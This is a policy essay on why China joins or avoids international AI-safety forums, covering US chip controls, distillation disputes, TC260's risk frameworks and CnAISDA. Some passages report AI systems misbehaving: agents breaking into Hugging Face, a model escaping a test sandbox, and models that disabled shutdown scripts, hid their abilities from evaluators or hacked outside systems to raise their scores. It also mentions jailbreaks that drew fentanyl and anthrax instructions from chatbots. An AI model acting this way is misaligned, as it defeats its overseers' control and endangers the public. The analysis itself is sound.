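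China wants AI to raise growth at home. In August 2025 the State Council adopted an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through industry, public services and daily life, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Slow approval procedures would hinder adoption. A serious accident could too, by turning the public or foreign customers against Chinese AI, so lighter rules do not always serve growth.

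### US chip controls up to December 2026

The US export controls of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, expanded them a year later. Since November 2023, American suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery outside China. The bureau restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

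US policy on chip exports both tightened and loosened during 2025. In January the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which created a time of uncertainty for exporters, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

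The Commerce Department published the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) that January. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity the manufacturer shipped to US customers. Sellers also had to show that Chinese orders would not take factory capacity from American ones, and Chinese recipients had to screen remote users.

Chinese companies had a chance to comment on such terms before they took effect. In early 2026 the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance. Both companies suggested edits, but it is unclear whether the department adopted any. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration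 approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Not all of these chips were delivered, because the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200, according to an Nvidia filing cited by HeadTopics.

The next tightening came on 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which gave them the computing power without importing any hardware. The new rule brought such arrangements under export control. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* sets out the details:

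- Suppliers need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use their chips to provide significant computing capacity to companies with headquarters in China.
- Data centres already offering this service have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain approval.
- Shipments of the most advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence, because US officials see a high risk of diversion there. American companies in those countries can qualify for an exemption.
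- Some commercial recommendation systems, used by online shops and social media, are exempt.

The rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in such data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. How much it hurts them depends on enforcement, and the Commerce Department was already facing reports that it had overlooked smuggling.

By December, members of Congress were pushing bills to go further. One would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, and another would require the chips to have location tracking. The Business Times argued that these bills would prevent the president from using export controls as leverage in negotiations. That matters for the theory of Kastner and colleagues, because a hold-up works only if the other side can grant the concession being sought. If a president could no longer relax the controls, China would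 gain little by withholding cooperation on AI safety in the hope of better chips.

### The dispute over distillation

Despite chip controls, a company can still learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models whose owners forbid it.

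OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable R1 model had just startled investors. DeepSeek later stated, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its data might have contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures are Anthropic's own and do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying.

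Anthropic presented distillation as a safety problem as well as a property issue, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also argued that the episode strengthened the case for chip controls, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. But a rule against distillation would also protect the lead of American companies, even if its drafters sincerely wanted to prevent misuse. China therefore has a material reason to examine who benefits from a proposed safety measure, even when the measure is well founded.

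### Pax Silica

The United States has also organized other countries around its supply chain. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group for cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure, with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, counted 25 signatories of the group's founding declaration by August 2026. One of the group's stated aims is to "reduce coercive dependencies", and the Asia Society (2026) observed that this wording heavily implies that China is the coercive actor.

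Pax Silica deals mainly with supply, but its members have begun to take positions on AI rules. In June 2026 the US State Department named nearly three dozen countries that had signed a declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The United States and nine other participants signed another declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They affirmed that they should cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI.

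The group threatens both China's supplies and its sales. Members that buy chips, minerals and data centres from one another will buy less from China, and they could require sellers to meet any security requirements they agree on. But membership does not bring equal treatment by the United States. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration one day before Washington put Singapore on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

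### How the controls affect China's participation

These measures help explain why China asks for equal access and non-discrimination in forums that have no power over chips. The demand is easy to repeat, and Chinese diplomats can cite each text that includes it in the next negotiation. It can also win allies. The November rule put companies in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under new licence requirements, which gave their governments a grievance similar to China's. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering in trade "between China and other countries".

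The controls also give China reason to distrust safety rules, partly because both rely on some of the same tools. Researchers who want to prevent dangerous AI projects have proposed tracking the location of advanced chips, reporting large training runs and checking the identity of cloud customers. The United States already requires customer screening as a condition of selling chips to China, and the bill on location tracking is meant to stop smuggling. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that information given to an international safety body would help the United States find and close loopholes in the controls.

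China may still have an interest in some limits on AI development. A cap on the most capable models would bind the leading companies first, many of which are American. A country that is behind would gain time to catch up, provided it trusted the leader to comply. On material grounds, China might therefore support a verified cap on the most capable models but reject a reporting system for chips, even though both would slow dangerous projects. Its chip shortage adds to its reasons for both positions.

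China can also put pressure on the United States through its mineral exports. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for chip controls, and suspended the ban under a trade truce in November 2025. Its broader export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The minerals give China a threat to use when it bargains over chips, but they do not make it indispensable in the sense used by Kastner and colleagues, because an agreement on AI safety could work without them.

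Three days after the rule of 16 November, Xi and Trump agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If China used every source of leverage to obtain chips, it should have withheld this cooperation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's published account of the meeting did not mention chips. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its mineral ban until late January.

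The economic account can explain this restraint. The two leaders also discussed tariff reductions of about $60 billion and agreed to maintain their trade truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping a spiral of further controls. In the terms of the theory, China's outside option was poor because a quarrel would have left it worse off, so it invested in the relationship. But if China had refused, an analyst could have explained that just as easily by judging its options to be good. The theory is open to the same charge of circularity as Mukherjee's unless analysts assess those options before they see what China does.

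### Loss or unfair exclusion

Chinese officials rarely separate the economic harm of the controls from the insult of being singled out. In one statement on 4 June 2026, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian complained of damage to Chinese companies and told the United States to "stop its discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). After the November rule, the ministry cited harm to supply chains and a breach of market rules, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

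If China mainly objects to the loss, a larger supply of chips should satisfy it, even under special conditions, but if it mainly objects to the exclusion, more chips will not help much until it can get them on the same conditions as other countries.

The H200 sales look like a test of this, because Washington offered useful chips on terms that applied only to China, and Beijing restricted the purchases. Mukherjee's theory allows for such a refusal, but Beijing also had a commercial reason. Huang argued that keeping Nvidia out of China shelters Chinese chipmakers from competition and helps them become stronger abroad. It would help to know which orders Beijing blocked. If it blocked only chips that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could replace, it was probably protecting industry. If it also blocked chips that nobody in China could make, and objected to the terms of sale, exclusion would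 be the better explanation.

Alibaba and ByteDance evidently thought the terms were worth negotiating, which suggests they wanted the chips more than they resented the conditions. But companies are not responsible for the country's standing, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what Xi or the foreign ministry wanted.

China's reaction to a measure that singled it out but caused it no economic loss would be more informative. The May 2026 guidance was close to such a measure, since it restated a requirement that had been in force for more than two years, and He's complaint about discrimination followed four days later. But a restated rule can still cause losses if officials start to enforce it seriously. If Beijing protested just as strongly against a restriction that hurt Chinese companies but applied equally to every foreign buyer, discrimination would not be its main grievance.

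If only one side of the bargain changed at a time, the evidence about China's motives would be even clearer. The United States could allow sales of better chips to China while keeping it out of the groups that draft AI rules, or other states could give China an equal part in the drafting while the chip controls stayed in place. Trump has suggested that sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could begin in two or three years. If Washington allowed those sales without offering China a new role in writing the rules, a rise in Chinese cooperation on AI safety would point to material interest as the motive.

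## Security: Party rule, freedom of action and fear of the technology

China's security concerns about AI both limit and encourage its cooperation with other countries. The Party wants to control information at home and stay free to develop the technology, so it is wary of rules that would give foreigners data or a say in its decisions. But Chinese leaders and scientists also fear that AI will help terrorists, cause accidents or escape human control. A dangerous model built in one country can do harm in others, which gives China a reason to make agreements even with governments it distrusts.

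### Issues close to the survival of Party rule

In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, the political scientists Weiss and Wallace (2021) use two domestic variables to explain how authoritarian states like China choose among international rules. Centrality is how much an issue matters to the regime's survival, and heterogeneity is how divided domestic interests are over it. China resists international rules on issues central to Party rule. Where ministries, provinces or industries disagree, China's behaviour is less predictable, because it depends on which of them has the most influence and on whether the others carry out what Beijing has promised.

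Weiss and Wallace illustrated the argument with six fields, including climate change, internet governance and arms control. They thought Party rule conflicts with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order in which states respect one another's sovereignty and keep markets under domestic control. China's status plays no part in this explanation, because a regime worried about its survival would reject international rules on political speech even if its own diplomats had chaired the negotiations.

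Of all AI issues, political content bears most directly on Party rule. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess their systems, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Economic interests had some influence even on these rules, as the final version was less restrictive than the draft and gave development the same emphasis as safety.

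Chinese interests conflict more over some other AI issues, such as open-weight models, which win users abroad but are hard to control after release. China Media Project traced official support for open-source technology to the 2021 five-year plan. Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them.

Recent incidents support both sides. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate because more restricted American models had proved less useful. A month later, Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, escaped an isolated test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Standard, covers both incidents.

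A serious accident with an open-weight model could strengthen the ministries that want tighter control, so China Media Project was probably too confident that Xi's promises of open-source cooperation had made a reversal impossible.

### Freedom to develop and the cost of inspection

China's wish for freedom of action is plain even in its main document on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The framework names promoting AI innovation as the first priority of safety governance, though in the same sentence it makes preventing risk the starting point and ultimate aim.

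TC260 also lists export controls among the inherent risks of AI, alongside false outputs and poisoned training data. It complains that certain countries use technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" (in translation) to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This classification allows Chinese diplomats to raise US export controls in any forum on AI safety, even though a chip shortage is not a harm caused by an AI system.

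The same framework covers political control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework lists threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" among its risks, which American lists omit. The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI calls for respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign body that judged Chinese models by its own idea of trustworthiness would therefore be ruling on matters Beijing treats as domestic.

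Compliance with a limit on AI development is difficult to check from outside, because training a dangerous model can look much like any other heavy use of a data centre. An inspector might need records of chips and computing jobs, or access to the model itself. In China, these could reveal how companies obtained restricted chips, what work they do for the military and which topics they censor. American companies and agencies would also have secrets to protect.

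China does accept international inspectors in some fields. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and inspectors visit its chemical plants under the same rules that apply to the United States. But inspecting a chemical plant reveals little about censorship, and AI inspections would expose more of what the Party wants to protect.

China's own AI regulation relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. According to The Standard, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. This is a choice about domestic regulation, so it is weaker evidence than a refusal of foreign inspectors would be.

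Fear of foreign AI strengthens China's wish for freedom of action. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government with this fear would welcome limits on American models, but it would also want capable models of its own for defence. Without inspection, it would have little reason to trust the United States to keep to a limit that applied to both countries.

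### Warnings from Chinese scientists

Some of China's best-known AI experts have warned of catastrophe for years. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a more powerful "new species". "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings about AI that escapes human control or falls into the wrong hands.

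Zeng Yi, who worked on the UNESCO recommendation, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. He also signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, collected these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

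Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. He chaired the advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

The scientists' concern looks genuine. They have expressed it at home as well as abroad, and some began before the first AI safety summit made it diplomatically useful. They also have access to officials. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, and Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. But the leadership may not share their priorities. Party officials usually run the universities and can tolerate warnings that bring China goodwill abroad and do it no harm.

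### What Party leaders have said

The leadership's statements have become more specific. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting that set the Party's economic and social goals, decided to establish a system for supervising and regulating AI safety. It listed this goal alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations rather than catastrophe. In April 2025, after a study session on AI, the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

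In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi himself called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". But he was speaking to an international audience and also promoting China's plans for global AI governance. The Politburo statement is better evidence of real concern because it set tasks for Chinese officials.

China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as a sign that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. That inference is too strong, because an emergency plan can cover events that nobody thinks are imminent, and an AI *anquan* (safety or security) incident could also be a data leak or a computer network failure.

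*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The statements since then fit that description, showing more concern about loss of control but no sign that Beijing would hold back development because of it.

### Three versions of the risk framework

TC260 has revised its framework every year, so the three versions show how official thinking has changed. It presented the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), as a way to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the second as more detailed, with new principles for grading risks.

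| Version | Released | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself; some models have reportedly resisted shutdown, deceived evaluators and broken out of tests |

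In two years, TC260 went from discussing a hypothetical future to describing behaviour that developers and researchers had reported. Version 3.0 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities once they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 also proposed work on common international guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

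The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thought version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The Cyberspace Administration, which guided the work, has not rushed to make it law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the agency instead keeps its influence through the yearly updates. TC260's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 also create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*.

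China has gone further with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users must keep the final say over decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

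These measures would impose costs on Chinese companies, so they are better evidence of concern than speeches. But Chinese authorities will write and enforce the measures and can relax them when they wish, so adopting them would not mean that Beijing would accept similar duties under an international agreement.

The record on testing is weaker. Several Chinese institutions test models for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on how to make hazardous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. In late 2025 China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but OpenAI had since blocked. DeepSeek's own technical papers reported that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable ones.

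China Media Project's tests were informal and covered few models. But Chinese regulators have required companies to screen for political content since 2023, and companies delayed their chatbots for months that year while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules. Such a simple trick still worked on two leading models more than two years later, which suggests that Beijing worries less about biological weapons than about dissent.

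### CnAISDA: a seat abroad or concern at home?

CnAISDA reflects both scientists' fears and the government's diplomatic aims. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Several of them spoke favorably of the idea at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become China's institute.

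After months without an official announcement, CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, as a network rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that the network had government support.

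Singer and colleagues judged that this support probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA's main task was to represent China abroad, and it did not test Chinese models itself. It had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

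MIRI was more hopeful, citing CnAISDA and statements by Xi, other leaders and the scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. But it collected promising signals and left out the others. For example, it quoted TC260's warning about self-improving AI from version 3.0, but not the same document's priority on innovation or complaint about export controls. Many of its quotations also come from speeches to foreign audiences, where talk of cooperation is to be expected.

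The Carnegie judgement fits the evidence on CnAISDA better. A government that mainly wanted an institute to find dangerous models would have given it staff and a mandate to test them. The institute's limits do not show how much the leadership fears AI, because the leadership can act on its fears through the Cyberspace Administration and TC260. Singer and colleagues also wrote before the 2026 agent policy and the later versions of the risk framework, which strengthen the case that the leadership is concerned. Taking part in international discussions could also serve security, since China learns from them what other governments know about dangerous systems.

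CnAISDA's founding text combines the two aims. In it, members called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause catastrophe or threaten human existence, and for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading, but they did not propose an inspectorate. They also wanted the UN at the centre of governance and more help for countries with less AI capacity.

Chinese industry borrowed a foreign idea in a similar way. In 2024 companies from several countries promised to set risk thresholds for their most advanced models, but at first Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a separate set of commitments from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. Beijing could thus promote much of the same practice without making its companies accountable to a foreign process.

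### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development" and did not offer to slow down.

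It is less clear what Guo was rejecting, but he may have objected more to China being named as the threat than to warnings about the technology. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translated the same remark as a warning against "threat narratives", and reported that the question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens US national security. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treated the reply as a response to Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities.

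On 15 September Bloomberg asked the ministry to explain its view and assess the risk of AI-made biological weapons, according to Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). Guo's response was milder this time. He said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and he backed the UN as the main forum. The statement, quoted at length in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), did not endorse a slowdown either.

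The two replies are consistent with a government that accepts the danger but will not let American companies decide how fast AI develops. They do not show how China would respond to a cap on the most capable models. Amodei combined his appeal for a slowdown with a call to hold China back, so Beijing had reason to reject the two together whatever it thought of a slowdown. The delay of Chinese chatbots in 2023 shows that Beijing will delay products when its own regulator makes the decision.

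### Cooperation without intrusive checks

If security drives China's participation, China would probably cooperate on dangers that also threaten its own people, as long as agreements don't require intrusive checks. It could share warnings about dangerous models, join research on keeping AI under human control, and work with other states against terrorists who use AI. It could also agree to general principles, such as human control over nuclear weapons. It would find limits on autonomous weapons harder to accept, because they would restrict its armed forces.

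China can be expected to refuse arrangements that give outsiders information or control, such as foreign inspection of its data centres, an international register of its chips, or outside rules on what its models may say. Equal treatment might make inspection more acceptable, as it did for chemical plants, but it would probably make little difference to rules on political speech. Analysts can identify which issues are central to the Party beforehand from what it already censors at home, instead of calling an issue central only after China refuses.

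China's behaviour is likely to be least predictable on open-weight models, where its commercial and security interests conflict. An accident with a Chinese model could change the balance between those interests, especially if it threatened public order. China would probably respond first with stricter rules at home. It might then offer to cooperate abroad, but more likely on warnings and emergency contacts than on inspections.

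## Where the accounts predict different behaviour

The three accounts predict much of the same behaviour from China. A government will usually sign a harmless declaration and stay out of a treaty that intrudes on its politics, whether it wants equal standing, commercial gain or the survival of one-party rule. Evidence can favour one account over the others only where their predictions differ.

### Six questions about a forum

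An analyst can work out what each account predicts for a forum by answering six questions from its written rules, membership list and negotiating record. It helps if two people answer them separately, preferably without knowing what China did.

| Question | What to look for | Account that needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lead? | Whether China can hold the chair on the same terms as the United States | Status |
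| Who drafts? | Whether Chinese officials help write the text or only comment on it | Status |
| How do members decide? | Whether China's vote counts for as much as that of any leading power | Status, economic |
| Does anything single China out? | Clauses or entry conditions that apply only to China, or that negotiators meant for it | Status |
| What does joining cost? | Money, markets and freedom of action; access for outsiders to data or political decisions | Economic, security |
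| What can China get elsewhere? | The best substitute, including acting alone | Economic |

The first two questions measure institutional openness, and the next two measure procedural fairness. Together, the answers determine which strategy Mukherjee's theory predicts. The economic account's prediction also depends on whether the forum would fail without China. The answers need dates because they change over time. Since July 2026, for example, China has had WAICO as an outside option for some kinds of cooperation.

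The next table gives each account's predictions. A prediction is in bold if it differs from both of the others.

| Type of forum | Status | Economic | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club that drafts its rules and admits members without China | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Voluntary summit whose host drafts the text | **Attends, but presses for a share in the drafting and may not sign** | Signs if the text costs little | Signs if the text brings no intrusive checks |
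| The same summit, once China has a share in the drafting | **Goes further than before, even if the text is no better for China** | Changes little | Changes little |
| Universal body with equal votes | **Supports it on most subjects, even when outvoted** | **Leads where a majority helps its trade or bargaining** | **Backs texts on sovereignty and resists outside monitoring** |
| Body that China founded | **Leads, even at a loss** | **Leads while the returns cover the cost** | **Leads, and keeps inspection out of the rules** |
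| Standards body with open procedures | **Follows the procedure even when it loses** | **Does most where its companies have most to sell** | **Does most on threats to China, and guards its control of content** |
| Binding limit on equal terms, without inspection | **Accepts, even at a material cost** | **Accepts if its rivals give up as much or pay for its consent** | **Accepts if the danger matters more than the lost freedom** |
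| Binding limit on equal terms, with inspection | **Accepts some inspection** | **Names a price** | **Refuses where inspectors could see censorship or military work** |

The accounts predict tendencies, and some of their predictions differ less than the table suggests. For instance, China's refusal to sign at a summit could also be a hold-up, in which it withholds its signature to win concessions because it thinks the summit would look pointless without it. The accounts would then differ on whether China asks for chips and tariff cuts or for a different role at the summit.

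### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. They began in earnest in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, and China took no part in them.

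China could not lead or help draft the convention. The negotiating committee's officers all came from member states, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Its observers eventually included 14 non-member states, among them the United States, Japan, Ghana and Peru, but not China. Only members could vote, and admitting a new observer required every member's consent.

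The voting rules are a poor guide to who had influence, though. Neither China nor the United States had a vote, but Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. American negotiators, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would not accept binding rules for private companies. The final treaty lets each party choose how it deals with companies.

The treaty does not mention China, but US officials saw it partly as a tool for competing with rivals such as China. They wanted it to cover national security, so that states that disrespect human rights could join only by accepting limits on their security services. The EU's negotiators had no mandate for this, and the Americans gave way.

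Joining would place heavy obligations on China. The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each party to take measures against uses of AI that undermine the separation of powers or judicial independence, protect people's ability to form opinions freely, set up independent oversight, and report on its compliance within two years. The only reservation it allows is for federal states. It exempts defence and national security, and Beijing might try to fit censorship under the national security exemption, but that exemption presumes "respect for its democratic institutions and processes". Joining would not bring China chips or markets, and China can discuss AI at the UN without accepting any of these duties.

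All three accounts predict that China would stay out. The body was closed and unfair to it, the treaty offered it little material benefit, and independent oversight of how the state uses AI could threaten Party rule. China's absence therefore supports none of the accounts over the others.

China has not had the chance to refuse to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Only Council members, the EU and states that helped draft the treaty may sign it. The Council can invite other states only after the treaty enters into force, and only with the consent of every party. Entry into force takes five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

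The status account predicts that a rising power facing a closed and unfair institution will try to discredit it as well as stay out. China's 2023 complaint about "exclusive groups" fits this prediction, but it was general and China gave up nothing by making it. The account would have stronger support if Chinese diplomats had spent effort or money persuading countries outside Europe, such as Uruguay, not to sign.

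Other countries' signatures are no easier to interpret. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh's argument that governments gain a good reputation by signing a treaty and can put off the detailed changes at home. Signing does oblige them not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But if China signed without ratifying, we would learn little more about its motives than from a signature on a summit declaration.

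### The Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima Process

The Global Partnership on AI, which runs joint projects on responsible AI, is also a club, but membership requires much less. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020 on the basis of "shared democratic values", according to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States had at first stayed out, and when it joined, the White House's chief technology officer said that shared democratic principles were needed to counter China's record of "twisting technology", according to Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*.

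Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members had no legally binding obligations and could admit a new member by a two-thirds vote. In 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies. Admission now requires consensus, so a single member can keep an applicant out. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, applicants must also adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, have a record of promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights", have suitable experts and pay 20,000 euros a year. China is not on the list of 46 member countries.

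Members take part on an equal footing, and the membership conditions allow some authoritarian states to join, since GPAI (2026) welcomed Saudi Arabia in February. Fear of inspection can't explain China's absence from such a body, but China would also gain little by joining, and any member could have vetoed it. Its absence is therefore at least as much evidence of the members' choices as of its own. An application would be more informative, especially if China knew it would have to endorse principles it did not write.

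In the Hiroshima Process, the G7 group of rich democracies wrote the rules before bringing in other countries. It agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, and Japan launched a Friends Group for other supporters in May 2024. KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024) described the group as a framework of "like-minded nations". According to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the group had 57 countries and one region by October 2025. Five months later it had 66 countries and regions.

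Newcomers to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group can lead projects. The group's action plan (2026) lists workshops run by Thailand and Singapore and contributions from American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but it includes no Chinese company or agency. Supporting rules that the G7 has already written would make China a follower, so the status account predicts that China would stay away. Under the fairness and interests accounts, China has little to gain or fear from joining. China's absence is therefore slightly better evidence for the status account here than in the Council of Europe, but only if Japan would have let China in.

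### Two useful comparisons

Forums that were open to China from the start allow better tests. One kind of test compares cases where the stakes are the same but the rules differ, as Mukherjee's historical studies do. Suppose a summit excludes China from the drafting one year and fully includes it the next, and the two texts contain similar commitments. The status account predicts that China will cooperate more the second time, while the other two predict little change.

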